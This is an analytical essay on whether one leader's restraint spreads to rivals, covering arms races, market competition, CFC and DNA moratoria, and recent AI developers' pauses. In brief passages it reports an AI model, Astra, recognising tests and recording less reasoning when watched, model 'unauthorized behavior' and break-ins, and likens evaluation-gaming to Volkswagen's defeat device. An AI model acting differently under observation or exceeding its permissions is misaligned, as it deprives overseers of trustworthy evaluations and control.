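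These weak results don't prove that rivals ignore each other. A shock that affects both rivals can look like imitation, and a government may respond to what it expects its rival to do, which yearly budgets don't show. Soviet spending was also secret, and in 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defense. Any earlier test that used the CIA's figures therefore relied on very different numbers.

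Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, summed up the pessimistic view in 1979: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." American spending had fallen sharply after the Vietnam War, while the CIA thought Soviet spending was still rising steadily. But in 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had barely grown since 1976. So Brown was probably wrong about the few years before he spoke, though a struggling Soviet economy is a likelier explanation for the slowdown than American restraint.

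The weapons the Soviets built did depend on the United States. In interviews that Zilinskas draws on, former Soviet planners described their new weapons as mostly reactions to American ones, or copies of them. For example, they followed the American lead in missile accuracy, early warning systems and missiles with several warheads. So even if Soviet spending didn't fall when American spending did, the Soviets could have built less advanced weapons if the Americans had invented less. This supports the view that followers slow down because they depend on the leader, even when they don't intend to copy its restraint.

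### What separates the cases

The table compares the six cases in which a leader actually held back.

| Case | Did the rival already want restraint? | Could the rival check? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British battleships, 1906–8 | No | Yes | Germany built faster |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | A few officers did | Only partly | The Soviet Union expanded in secret |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Yes, for a time | Not fully underground | Lasted almost three years |
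| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Treaty within eight weeks |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Yes, strongly | No | The Soviet Union matched the cuts |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | No | Yes | Allies joined, main rivals did not |

The results fit the rival's existing goals much better than its ability to verify the other side's restraint. Germany had excellent information about Britain's cuts and still built faster, while Gorbachev made huge cuts without verification. This counts against the strongest form of the view that restraint spreads only when others can verify it. Verification probably matters more for sustaining restraint than for starting it, since the moratorium ended partly over inspections and the 1991 pledges later led to disputes.

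A rival's response also depends on who wins the argument inside its government. Bülow wanted to slow down and Tirpitz didn't, and some Soviet officers doubted the value of biological weapons while Smirnov promoted them. A leader's restraint gives the rival's more cautious officials an argument, but that rarely seems to be enough when their opponents control the program.

This reasoning risks being circular, because a rival's wish for restraint is easier to see after the rival has shown some. The evidence of what a rival wanted is strongest where it predates the leader's move, as with Tirpitz's laws since 1898 and Gorbachev's proposals before 1991. It is weakest for 1963, when Khrushchev had recently rejected much the same treaty.

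The sample is also small and far from random. Four of the six cases are between Washington and Moscow, and people remember dramatic exchanges better than quiet ones. If neither side ever built a weapon, there may be no famous decision for historians to study. Supporters and opponents of unilateral restraint can each find an example that suits them. The choice of end date also matters, since the moratorium looked like a success in 1960 but a failure in late 1961.

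Commercial AI differs from weapons in ways that mostly make restraint less likely to spread. A government that cuts its arsenal saves money, and Sokov and Potter think this was an important motive for Gorbachev. An AI company that delays a model loses sales, so its rivals have a financial reason to carry on. A country that stops building weapons keeps the ones it has, whereas a leading AI model can fall behind within months.

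On the other hand, AI developers may have more reason to fear their own products than navies did, since battleships endangered only the enemy. Fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests reached the countries that carried them out, which gave each government a reason to stop testing whatever its rival did. If developers come to see an uncontrolled AI as a danger to themselves, the 1963 halt in atmospheric testing is a better guide to their behavior than the naval race of 1908.

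## What markets, technical standards and scientific moratoria show

Companies competing for customers face different pressures from governments that fear losing a war. If the first company to sell a product usually keeps the market, a follower has a strong reason to overtake a leader that slows down, and the leader has a strong reason not to slow down.

### Does being first pay?

In the 1980s, most business researchers thought that being the first to enter a market gave a company an advantage. In the database they relied on most, these pioneers had an average market share of 29%, and 70% of market leaders were pioneers. But the database left out companies that had failed, and it let companies classify themselves, with more than half calling themselves pioneers.

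Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied 50 product categories, from chewing gum to video games, using books and magazines written while each market was young. For 36 categories, they had enough information to measure how well the first company to sell the product did. They compared these pioneers with "early leaders", the companies with the largest share when each market began to grow quickly.

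| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

On average, the early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers, and five years after them in categories that began after the Second World War. For example, 3M was selling office copiers nine years before Xerox, which most people think invented the market.

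The comparison is biased in favor of early leaders, because a company counts as one only if it has already succeeded. Golder and Tellis also measured market share, not profit, and a pioneer may earn a lot before it fails. But UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 2003 study that found being first lowers long-run profits on average.

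In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery point out that later entrants can benefit from the pioneer's investments and learn from its mistakes. Lieberman writes in a later encyclopedia entry, *First mover advantage*, that an early lead can last only if the pioneer can keep its technology to itself, seize scarce resources, make it costly for customers to switch, or benefit from network effects (a product becoming more useful as more people use it).

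AI companies have trouble keeping a technological lead because their methods leak within months. They can reserve chips and electricity years ahead, but Lieberman thinks seizing scarce resources seldom gives a large advantage in practice. He also warns that a technological lead is hard to keep where technology changes quickly, and AI developers release a new generation every few months. A 2016 study summarized by UCLA Anderson Review found that European mobile phone companies that pioneered second-generation networks lost their advantage in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

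First place in AI is therefore probably worth less commercially than executives assume, which weakens one reason for followers to speed up when the leader pauses. But an established leader still has some reason to worry. Golder and two other colleagues later tracked market leaders in 125 categories between 1921 and 2010 and found that a brand that loses the lead almost never regains it, according to ARF's *Key Elements of Long Term Market Leadership*.

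### When customers follow each other

The risk of falling behind is greatest in markets with network effects. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives the telephone as a direct example, because its value depends on how many other people have one. A personal computer benefits indirectly, because popular computers attract more software. The paper also finds that if customers expect one company to dominate, they will pay more for its product, which can make the expectation come true. A company with a large network therefore tends to resist making its product compatible with its competitors' products.

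A market "tips" when a small lead grows by itself until one product takes nearly all of it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that chance can decide which product wins, and that the winner needn't be the better one. Suppose customers arrive one at a time and choose between two formats, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and each customer buys the format they prefer unless the other leads by more than ten users. Once A is 11 users ahead, even people who prefer B buy A, and B never sells another unit.

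Before anyone has bought either format, A and B each have a 50% chance of winning. If A isn't ready and the first five customers all buy B, A's chance falls to 27%. If the first ten buy B, it falls below 5%. Without network effects, A would lose only those five or ten sales.

### Why companies may all wait

Network effects can also keep every company on an old standard that they all want to leave. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner explained why in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). The following example simplifies their argument.

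Two firms can each switch permanently to a new standard, either now or after waiting to see what the other does. If both switch, each gains an amount v, which is known only to that firm and is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5. A firm that switches alone loses 3. A firm that doesn't switch neither gains nor loses.

A firm with a positive v will follow if the other goes first. Going first therefore gives an even chance of gaining v and an even chance of losing 3, which is worth 0.5v − 1.5 on average. Waiting is worth qv, where q is the chance that the other firm goes first. If firms go first only when v is above some cutoff c, then q is (5 − c) / 10. A firm exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, so

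0.5c − 1.5 = c(5 − c) / 10

which gives c² = 15, or c ≈ 3.9. If both firms' gains are between 0 and 3.9, each would happily follow but neither starts. This happens in 60% of the cases in which both would gain from switching.

If a firm lost 1 instead of 3 by moving alone, the cutoff would fall to about 2.2 and the firms would get stuck in only 20% of those cases. Reducing the loss from moving first can therefore help a lot. Farrell and Saloner also found that firms don't get stuck if they know each other's preferences, and that talking beforehand solves the problem when both want to switch but can make matters worse when they disagree.

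Some AI companies may be in this position, privately willing to slow down but unwilling to go first. A short delay that does little harm to one of them could lead others to slow down too. But as in the assurance game described earlier, this works only for companies that would rather slow down together than win.

### VHS and Betamax

Sony began selling its Betamax home video recorder in Japan in the spring of 1975. A smaller company, JVC, introduced the incompatible VHS format in October 1976. Betamax's share of production fell from 56% in 1977 to 40% in 1978, 20% in 1984 and 0.3% by 1988, according to *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992).

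Sony's Betamax lost to VHS despite an 18-month head start, and a shorter delay in finding allies hurt it badly. In July 1975, Hitachi asked for a license to make Betamax machines. Sony refused because it was still extending the recording time from one hour to two and mainly wanted to win over Matsushita, Japan's consumer electronics giant. By December, Hitachi had chosen JVC's VHS format, which wasn't on sale yet, and it then helped JVC recruit other companies. Sony approached Matsushita again in March 1976, but Matsushita, which owned much of JVC, also chose VHS.

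Matsushita could make video recorders cheaply and in huge numbers. When the American company RCA asked for a machine that could record a football game, Matsushita's engineers took two months to double the recording time to four hours. By 1978, the VHS group had about two thirds of Japan's production capacity. Film rental shops later stocked more VHS tapes, which gave customers another reason to buy VHS. The Dutch company Philips brought out a technically impressive format in 1980, but that format had only 3% of sales in six major countries in 1983.

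Even this market shifted to VHS slowly. Betamax sales rose every year until 1984, though its market share fell. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated the American market and found no point at which VHS's lead became irreversible. Sony might have recovered with better decisions, so the case shows that delay can hurt a company in such a market, but not that losing a few months always decides the outcome.

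Sony had also learned to distrust cooperation. In 1970, it seemed ready to release a smaller video recorder, but agreed with JVC and Matsushita on a bulkier design that all three could make. Sony's managers came to see this as a mistake, and in 1974 they prepared to manufacture Betamax before asking anyone else to adopt it. An AI company that held back for a joint agreement and felt it had lost by doing so might also be harder to persuade next time.

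### Do AI models lock customers in?

AI models have much weaker network effects than video formats, because one person's use of Claude doesn't make it much more useful to the next person. Most customers also use more than one model. In a survey by the investor a16z, 81% of large companies were using or testing three or more model families (*Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*). *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82% of 170 chatbot users, a small and tech-savvy sample, used at least two.

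In an IBM survey of 1,000 executives in early 2026, 71% thought it would be difficult to change their main AI supplier or model, according to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*. Lower prices don't seem to draw many customers away either. *State of AI* (2026) studied a service that gives access to many models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use.

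But market shares have changed a lot even though few customers switched suppliers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. These figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Only 11% of business teams changed supplier in a year. Spending was growing so quickly that a company could gain share mainly by winning new business, often from customers who also kept their old supplier.

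A leader that delays a model for a few months would therefore probably lose new business but keep most of its existing customers, and could win new ones later with a better model. The leader could still come to dominate the market if its models help it build their successors faster than anyone else can, but market share is of little use in judging that risk.

### Intel's unplanned slowdown

Intel led the world in chip manufacturing for decades, until technical problems slowed it down. It had planned to sell chips made with its 10-nanometer process in 2016. In July 2015, it postponed them to the second half of 2017, and in April 2018 it postponed large-scale production to 2019. Intel had attempted a much bigger jump in transistor density than in earlier generations, and too many of the chips were faulty.

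Its Taiwanese competitor TSMC, which makes chips for other companies, carried on. It began mass-producing 7-nanometer chips in spring 2018. These were roughly as dense as Intel's 10-nanometer chips, since the names of chip generations no longer correspond to real measurements. TSMC moved on to 5-nanometer chips in 2020.

AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, had sold its factories years earlier and could use TSMC's. It announced in August 2018 that it would make its most advanced products there, and it released 7-nanometer processors for PCs in July 2019 and for servers the next month. AMD's executives said they had planned the server chip assuming Intel would be on time, so Intel's delay doesn't seem to have made AMD speed up, though it left AMD with weaker competition than it had expected.

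Intel's customers left slowly. AMD's share of server processors was about 1% at the end of 2017, a little over 10% at the end of 2021 and more than 20% at the end of 2023. Intel's revenue kept growing and reached a record in 2021, six years after it announced the first delay. Intel's managers could see the technical lead disappear long before sales suffered.

TSMC didn't need Intel's discoveries because it had its own researchers, bought machines from many of the same suppliers, and had customers such as Apple who would pay for each new generation of chips. OpenAI and Google resemble TSMC in this respect more than Chinese AI developers do.

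Intel's delay shows that competitors with their own research and customers can keep advancing for years after the leader slows down. We can't learn from it whether rivals copy restraint, because nobody thought advanced chips were dangerous to make.

### Why California's car rules spread

California introduced the first American limits on car exhaust for the 1966 model year, and the federal government applied similar ones nationwide two years later. In 1967, Congress allowed only California to keep setting stricter rules than the rest of the country. In 1977, it allowed other states to adopt California's rules instead of the federal ones. In 1990, Congress tightened the national limits to roughly California's level, and California then set stricter ones again.

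In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect". Carmakers didn't want to lose such a large and rich market, so they built cleaner cars. Once they had paid for the technology, they had less reason to oppose the same rules elsewhere, and sometimes wanted them, because competitors would then have to pay too. German carmakers that already made cars with catalytic converters for the United States were more willing than their French and Italian rivals to accept stricter European rules. Vogel contrasts this with the "Delaware effect", in which states compete for companies by loosening their rules.

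Carmakers therefore adopted the restraint to keep their access to the market, and none had to go first out of conscience. The rules also had to be feasible. In 1990, California required zero-emission cars to make up 2% of the largest carmakers' sales there by 1998. The companies said that batteries weren't good enough, and in 1996 the state dropped the early targets.

AI companies depend on access to large markets too, and California and the European Union already have laws on advanced AI. A company can comply with some rules locally, though. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its next image-capable models from the European Union because of uncertainty about the law there, while releasing them elsewhere. This limits which models Europeans can use but doesn't slow Meta down.

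A rule about training would be harder to avoid in this way, because a developer trains a model once and then sells it everywhere. If Europe admitted only models whose developers had paused for certain safety tests during training, a company that wanted European customers would have to pause, which would delay the model for its other customers too. But the rule would apply only to models meant for sale in Europe, so it wouldn't cover a model that a company kept for its own research, or bind a Chinese developer that could do without European customers.

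Regulators also have to check how a product behaves outside the test. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An AI developer could similarly make a model safe enough to pass an evaluation without making it much safer in other situations.

### DuPont gives up CFCs

The chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), more than any other producer. CFCs were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, DuPont promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It then spent more than a decade arguing that the evidence wasn't good enough.

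On March 4, 1988, DuPont's chief executive, Richard Heckert, rejected a request from three US senators to keep this promise. On March 15, a panel of scientists organized by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the Northern Hemisphere. On March 24, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether.

The new evidence probably explains when DuPont acted, but the company could also afford to act. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. It had been working on substitutes, which it could expect to sell at higher prices if governments restricted the old chemicals. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that this opportunity helped turn DuPont into a supporter of regulation.

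Governments had also signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s, six months before DuPont's announcement. The treaty limited how far rivals could expand to take DuPont's customers, and it restricted trade with countries that refused to join. Other large producers came to accept a phase-out too. The European Community's governments agreed in March 1989 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1990 the treaty's members adopted the same goal. They later brought the date for rich countries forward to the end of 1995.

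It is hard to say how much DuPont's example influenced its rivals. It made a complete phase-out look practical, since the company that knew most about CFCs said it could manage without them. But rivals faced the same science and treaty, so their change of mind isn't good evidence that they copied DuPont. DuPont later planned to stop production a year before the legal deadline, but the US government asked it to continue because drivers still needed CFCs for their air conditioners.

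AI companies don't have a substitute like DuPont's. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, but the capability that customers want from an AI model is also what makes it dangerous. The cost of holding back also differs between companies. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and could survive a long pause in AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all of theirs from AI.

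AI companies also have no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs. A CFC ban is easier to check than a limit on AI training would be, because air samples can reveal CFC emissions but not a secret training run. In 2018, scientists found from air samples that someone was producing a banned CFC again, and other researchers soon traced much of it to eastern China.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

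In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other American scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. Berg had already postponed an experiment of the second kind.

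Nobody could enforce the moratorium, but no scientist is known to have broken it during the seven months it lasted. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to replace it with safety precautions that depended on the danger of each experiment. For many experiments, researchers would use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. The participants still advised against attempting the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its research grants.

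The moratorium ended because scientists thought they had found a way to do most of the work safely and were very eager to resume it. Asking them to delay a few kinds of experiment for a few months was much easier than asking them to give up the field.

The profession was small enough for the moratorium to work. Few laboratories had the skills, and the people who ran them knew each other and depended on their peers' good opinion. Many of the field's leaders had called for the moratorium, so a scientist who complied had less reason to fear that those leaders would get ahead. The leaders also controlled some of the materials. Stanley Cohen, one of the signatories, supplied other laboratories with a ring of DNA for carrying genes into bacteria, and asked them not to use it for the hazardous experiments. Leading AI companies also attach conditions to the use of their models, but Anthropic's accusations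 about distillation suggest that some rivals ignore them.

Restraint became harder once there was money to be made. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco was racing a Harvard group to clone the gene for rat insulin, and used a ring of DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved ring. The next year, Genentech and its partners became the first to make human insulin in bacteria. Because they had built the gene from chemicals, the rules on natural human DNA didn't apply to them. The Harvard group had to take its human insulin work to a high-security laboratory in England.

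AI researchers at rival companies also know each other, and many of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But an AI researcher who wants to postpone a training run has to persuade an employer with investors and competitors, whereas Berg could postpone his experiment himself.

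## What rivals did when AI developers delayed training or release

Since 2019, AI developers have delayed models for periods ranging from eleven days to nine months. It is fairly easy to find out what their rivals did next, but much harder to tell whether those rivals would have done the same without the delay.

### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). At first it released only a version about a twelfth as large, because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

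OpenAI had published a description of its method, so anyone with enough computing power could rebuild the model. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. That month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, put a full-size copy online. They estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They argued that others could do the same and that researchers needed such models to fight machine-written text.

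Some developers copied OpenAI's caution. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a model the same size as OpenAI's and also released it in stages. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he would publish his own copy of OpenAI's model, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Restraint probably spread here, because releasing a model in stages was a new idea and OpenAI was discussing it with people who had built similar models.

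But it took only one group that disagreed to make a full-size model public, so OpenAI's restraint delayed public access by about six months. Withholding the model also caused some of the copying, since people would have had no need to rebuild a model they could download. It didn't slow anyone's research, either. Nvidia announced a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters that August, and OpenAI went on to build GPT-3.

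### A chatbot that OpenAI had heard about

Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but released it only in March 2023. Google had kept its chatbot, LaMDA, mostly in-house since 2021, partly to protect its reputation.

Neither company's caution reassured OpenAI. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumors had spread inside OpenAI in the fall of 2022 that Anthropic was building a chatbot. OpenAI had been preparing to launch GPT-4, but first it quickly released ChatGPT, a chatbot based on an older model.

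If this account is right, OpenAI hurried to beat a competitor that was holding back. In the assurance game described earlier, a company holds back only if it thinks its rival probably will too, so a delay that a rival doesn't know about can't persuade that rival to wait. Announcing the delay might not have helped, though, because it would also have confirmed that Anthropic had a working chatbot and could launch it at any time.

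OpenAI was also holding back GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and then spent about six months making safer. It asked expert forecasters how to launch the model without speeding up the whole field, and they thought that waiting another six months would help. OpenAI launched it in March 2023 anyway, on the same day that Anthropic released Claude. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public a week later. ChatGPT, released less than four months earlier, had led both Anthropic and Google to stop holding back.

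### The six-month letter

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter in which it asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose one if developers couldn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

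No major developer paused. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but this wasn't a concession to the letter, and OpenAI continued to improve GPT-4. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini. Musk had registered xAI, a new AI company, two weeks before the letter came out, and the company released its first chatbot that November.

This episode is weak evidence about whether a slowdown spreads, because no leader slowed down. People who expect rivals to press on can still cite it, but the letter called for all developers to stop together and gave none of them a reason to go first. Musk's part in it suggests that signing such a letter does not reliably predict what the signer's company will do.

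Amodei now considers the letter premature. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports his argument that the models of 2023 couldn't act as coherent agents, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, a pause in 2023 would have given safety researchers more time but little to study.

### How soon rivals matched Mythos

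Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. It made models of this class generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

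The benchmark scores given earlier support this. In late May, OpenAI's best model was about six weeks behind Mythos Preview, a gap within the margin of error. A customer comparing the models on sale that month would have put OpenAI ahead, although Anthropic had a better model in-house.

Rivals seem to have taken longer to match Mythos's hacking skills, which were the reason for the restriction. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety framework. In October, Anthropic said that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was eight months after Anthropic first had such a model and about four months after it released one to the public.

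OpenAI put its strictest security rules on all work with its model Astra and slowed the release. Zhipu, by contrast, released GLM-5.3 as an open model, so anyone can download it, and Zhipu can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

OpenAI would probably have been careful with Astra even without Anthropic's example. Its framework had included a critical threshold since 2023, and the company had just had a serious security incident of its own. Mythos may still have made a restricted release look more normal.

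The restriction also doesn't seem to have slowed Zhipu for long. Because Zhipu gave up trying to extract the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, it probably got close to Mythos largely through its own work, perhaps with help from weaker models. This is evidence against the view that followers slow down when they have less to copy, at least for this skill.

A restricted release can leak, too. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorized group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

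### OpenAI's August pause

On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed its slowdown to the summer's security incident and the early evidence about Astra. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this later stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company wanted to see how its models behaved in smaller runs first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

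OpenAI had also paused any research work by its models that could run code or reach the internet. It reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume, and much of the work was still paused in mid-August. It gave priority to safety and alignment research when moving work to the newly secured systems. This is pacing in Amodei's sense, since capability research had to wait until security improved.

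Anthropic reported break-ins by its own models nine days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. Any caution the two companies shared that summer could have been a response to these incidents rather than to each other. Anthropic didn't slow down in response to the August pause. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that Altman wanted the whole industry to coordinate on shared safety standards but acted independently in the meantime.

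The pause delayed Astra but didn't stop it. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez blames competition, because rivals can win customers, investors and researchers every week a company holds back. That is plausible, but OpenAI may also have thought its new safeguards were good enough.

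### Support in September, and new models

Alberto reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support when Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12. Only Altman offered a concrete step, promising to admit outside evaluators.

Anthropic didn't stop competing either. Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a release in response to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and on September 22, ten days after the essay, it released Claude Opus 5.5. This doesn't strictly contradict the essay. Amodei had asked for slower improvement and said that progress would "still seem fast", and Opus 5.5 must have been nearly ready when the essay appeared. But a rival wondering whether Anthropic meant to slow down would have learned more from the release than from the essay.

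OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models. Problems with its own models explain the timing better than Amodei's essay, which came out eight days before the pause began. OpenAI has described the pause as safety and security work, and on September 28 it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's unauthorized behavior. The essay may still have made the pause easier to justify to investors and staff.

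Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days into this pause. The release can't have been a response to the pause, because a major release takes longer than two days to prepare. But it shows how a rival can benefit from a pause without reacting to it. Anthropic had a new product to sell while OpenAI wasn't even testing its best models.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Supporters of conditional restraint want to solve this problem. The problem didn't prevent OpenAI from pausing twice, but it might shorten the next pause.

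### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's competitors could have read about its delay in pretraining, the first main stage of training a model, five weeks before the delay became headline news on November 30. Tech Trenches found it among the risk factors in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26. Anthropic wrote that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect it better against theft.

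Anthropic may have been following OpenAI, since its delay came after OpenAI had announced one pause in August and finished another on October 1. Amodei says that Anthropic acted to hold itself to a higher standard, and he doesn't credit OpenAI. Still, the dates fit the idea that Anthropic followed OpenAI at least as well as the idea that Anthropic's calls for caution led OpenAI to pause.

On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, which society could raise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. They also proposed that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI decided to publish the perplexity of its models over time,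 although the figures are commercially sensitive, and said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

Altman and Brockman didn't announce a delay, and according to Tech Trenches they set no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Their ideas came from inside OpenAI, since Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity eight days earlier. Publishing the figures could help a later agreement by giving rivals another way to see how fast OpenAI is progressing. But thezvi, in *AI #197*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, so OpenAI hadn't stopped releasing better models that fall.

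Google also carried on. It released four Gemini 4 models that fall and said the last, released on November 18, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google must have started work on these models well before Anthropic disclosed its delay, so it wasn't taking advantage of the delay. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Amodei wants a legal speed limit on this process.

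By early December, no rival had announced a delay to match Anthropic's, but only a few days had passed, which is too soon to expect one. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Its rivals would then have to decide how to respond to a much longer delay.

### Why six weeks may amount to two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, less than 10% of the delay's length.

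Pretraining is only part of what an AI company does. In the scenario Lifland describes, Anthropic starts one training run six weeks late but continues the rest of its research. Its staff, still helped by its AI systems, can look for better algorithms and use the idle chips for experiments or for further training of existing models. The delayed run then benefits from six more weeks of discoveries. As a result, the delay sets Anthropic back by about 6% of the six weeks, or two and a half days.

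The project used a model of AI "takeoff", the period in which AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. In this kind of model, a rule against using the newest AI for capability research has a much larger effect. The table combines Lifland's figures with those from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the project's latest takeoff model. ASI means artificial superintelligence.

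| Wait before using each new model for capability research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposed law) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

In his figures, Lifland assumes that the rule stays in force throughout the takeoff. For the longer wait, he also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous.

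Making every new model wait delays superintelligence by more than a single wait, but by less than the sum of the waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a decisive level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is shorter because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

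Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and even 126 days is much less than that. Häggström wants AI companies to stop altogether. He compares the industry to a car driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing the car from 90 kilometers an hour to 85.

The project's forecasts have recently changed a lot. METR guessed in November that AI caused roughly 80% of the speedup it had found at Anthropic. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They now all expect full automation of AI research in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows down. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance before 2029. Modeling like this can show that one late training run matters less than a lasting limit on internal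 use, but it probably can't distinguish the effect of a two-day delay from that of, say, a ten-day one.

How much time the delay gains the world also depends on Anthropic's rivals. Suppose Anthropic would reach some dangerous capability on day 300 and OpenAI on day 320. A three-day setback at Anthropic would postpone the capability's arrival to day 303. A 42-day setback would move Anthropic to day 342, but OpenAI would still get there on day 320, so the world would gain only 20 days. Delaying the leader by more than its margin over the runner-up gains no extra time unless the runner-up slows down too.

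If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic's delay is a poor test of what rivals do when a leader slows down. A setback of a few days gives rivals almost nothing to exploit and little reason to change their plans. Rivals that ignored it might still respond to a real pause, and their failure to overtake Anthropic in 2027 wouldn't show that one is safe.

### Could anyone tell?

Outsiders can't verify that Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining is a real delay, and some doubt that it is. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's (2026) post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, the company described a normal gap between two runs as a pause.

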